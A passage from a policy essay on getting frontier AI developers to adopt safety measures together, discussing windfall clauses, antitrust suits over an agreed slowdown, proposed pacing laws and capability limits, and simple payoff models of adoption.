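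The leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for adoption. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Jensen and colleagues compare this pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and report that the leader has reason to offer it if the two are not too close in capability. A developer only three months behind may therefore be the hardest to win over, although its refusal would do the most harm.

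Bova and colleagues examine a "windfall clause", a promise by developers that whoever wins will give away part of any extremely large profits. The loser then has less to fear, which lowers enmity. Suppose the winner must donate half of its profits to causes that every developer values as highly as its own profits. An enmity of 0.5 would fall to 0.25, and a leader that is ahead by 0.2 could maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The clause takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no developer has to promise alone. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

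### Competition law and agreed limits

Developers that want to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

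Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey wanted clearer guidance. Gan suggests that this guidance could distinguish safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output. In the model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers, but customers must wait longer for better models. Gan doesn't claim this proves that an exemption would be harmless.

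A public authority could also raise assurance without an agreement between companies. Mengesha proposes a registry in which each developer files plans saying what it would do if certain dangers arose. Developers could post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. Each developer would then know more about what the others plan to do and have more reason to believe they will do it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would require frontier developers to do risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Most of these measures would raise assurance. A legal duty makes rivals more likely to comply, and evaluators inside a company could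 detect secret progress before the company releases a model.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

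A shared measure of capability could help, since Carlsson and colleagues' weakest-link groups did much better when they knew the exact threshold. But the measure must capture what matters and be hard to manipulate. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. If developers can comply with a limit while their models become more dangerous, their compliance gives rivals little assurance.

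Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of such plans warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Amodei's proposal also depends on which developers the law doesn't cover. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot released its weights, so American developers could lose much of their lead if they alone had to wait 60 to 90 days.

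Suppose a law binds four of the five producers, and the fifth is a foreign company that will adopt with probability 0.9. For each of the four, π rises from 0.66 to 0.9. In the first competitive example, where an adopter loses 9 if any producer refuses, each one's expected gain rises from 1.5 to 6.1.

In the example where refusers win business from adopters, the law forces four producers to adopt but makes refusal attractive to the fifth, which would gain 9 by refusing and 8 by adopting. A payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade it to adopt. The other four could each contribute about 0.25, which is less than the 4.25 each would lose if the fifth refused. The payment is small because the law already assures the fifth producer that its rivals will adopt. The politics may be harder, since American companies or taxpayers would be paying a Chinese competitor. A philanthropy could pay instead,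 or China could impose the same rule on its own developers.
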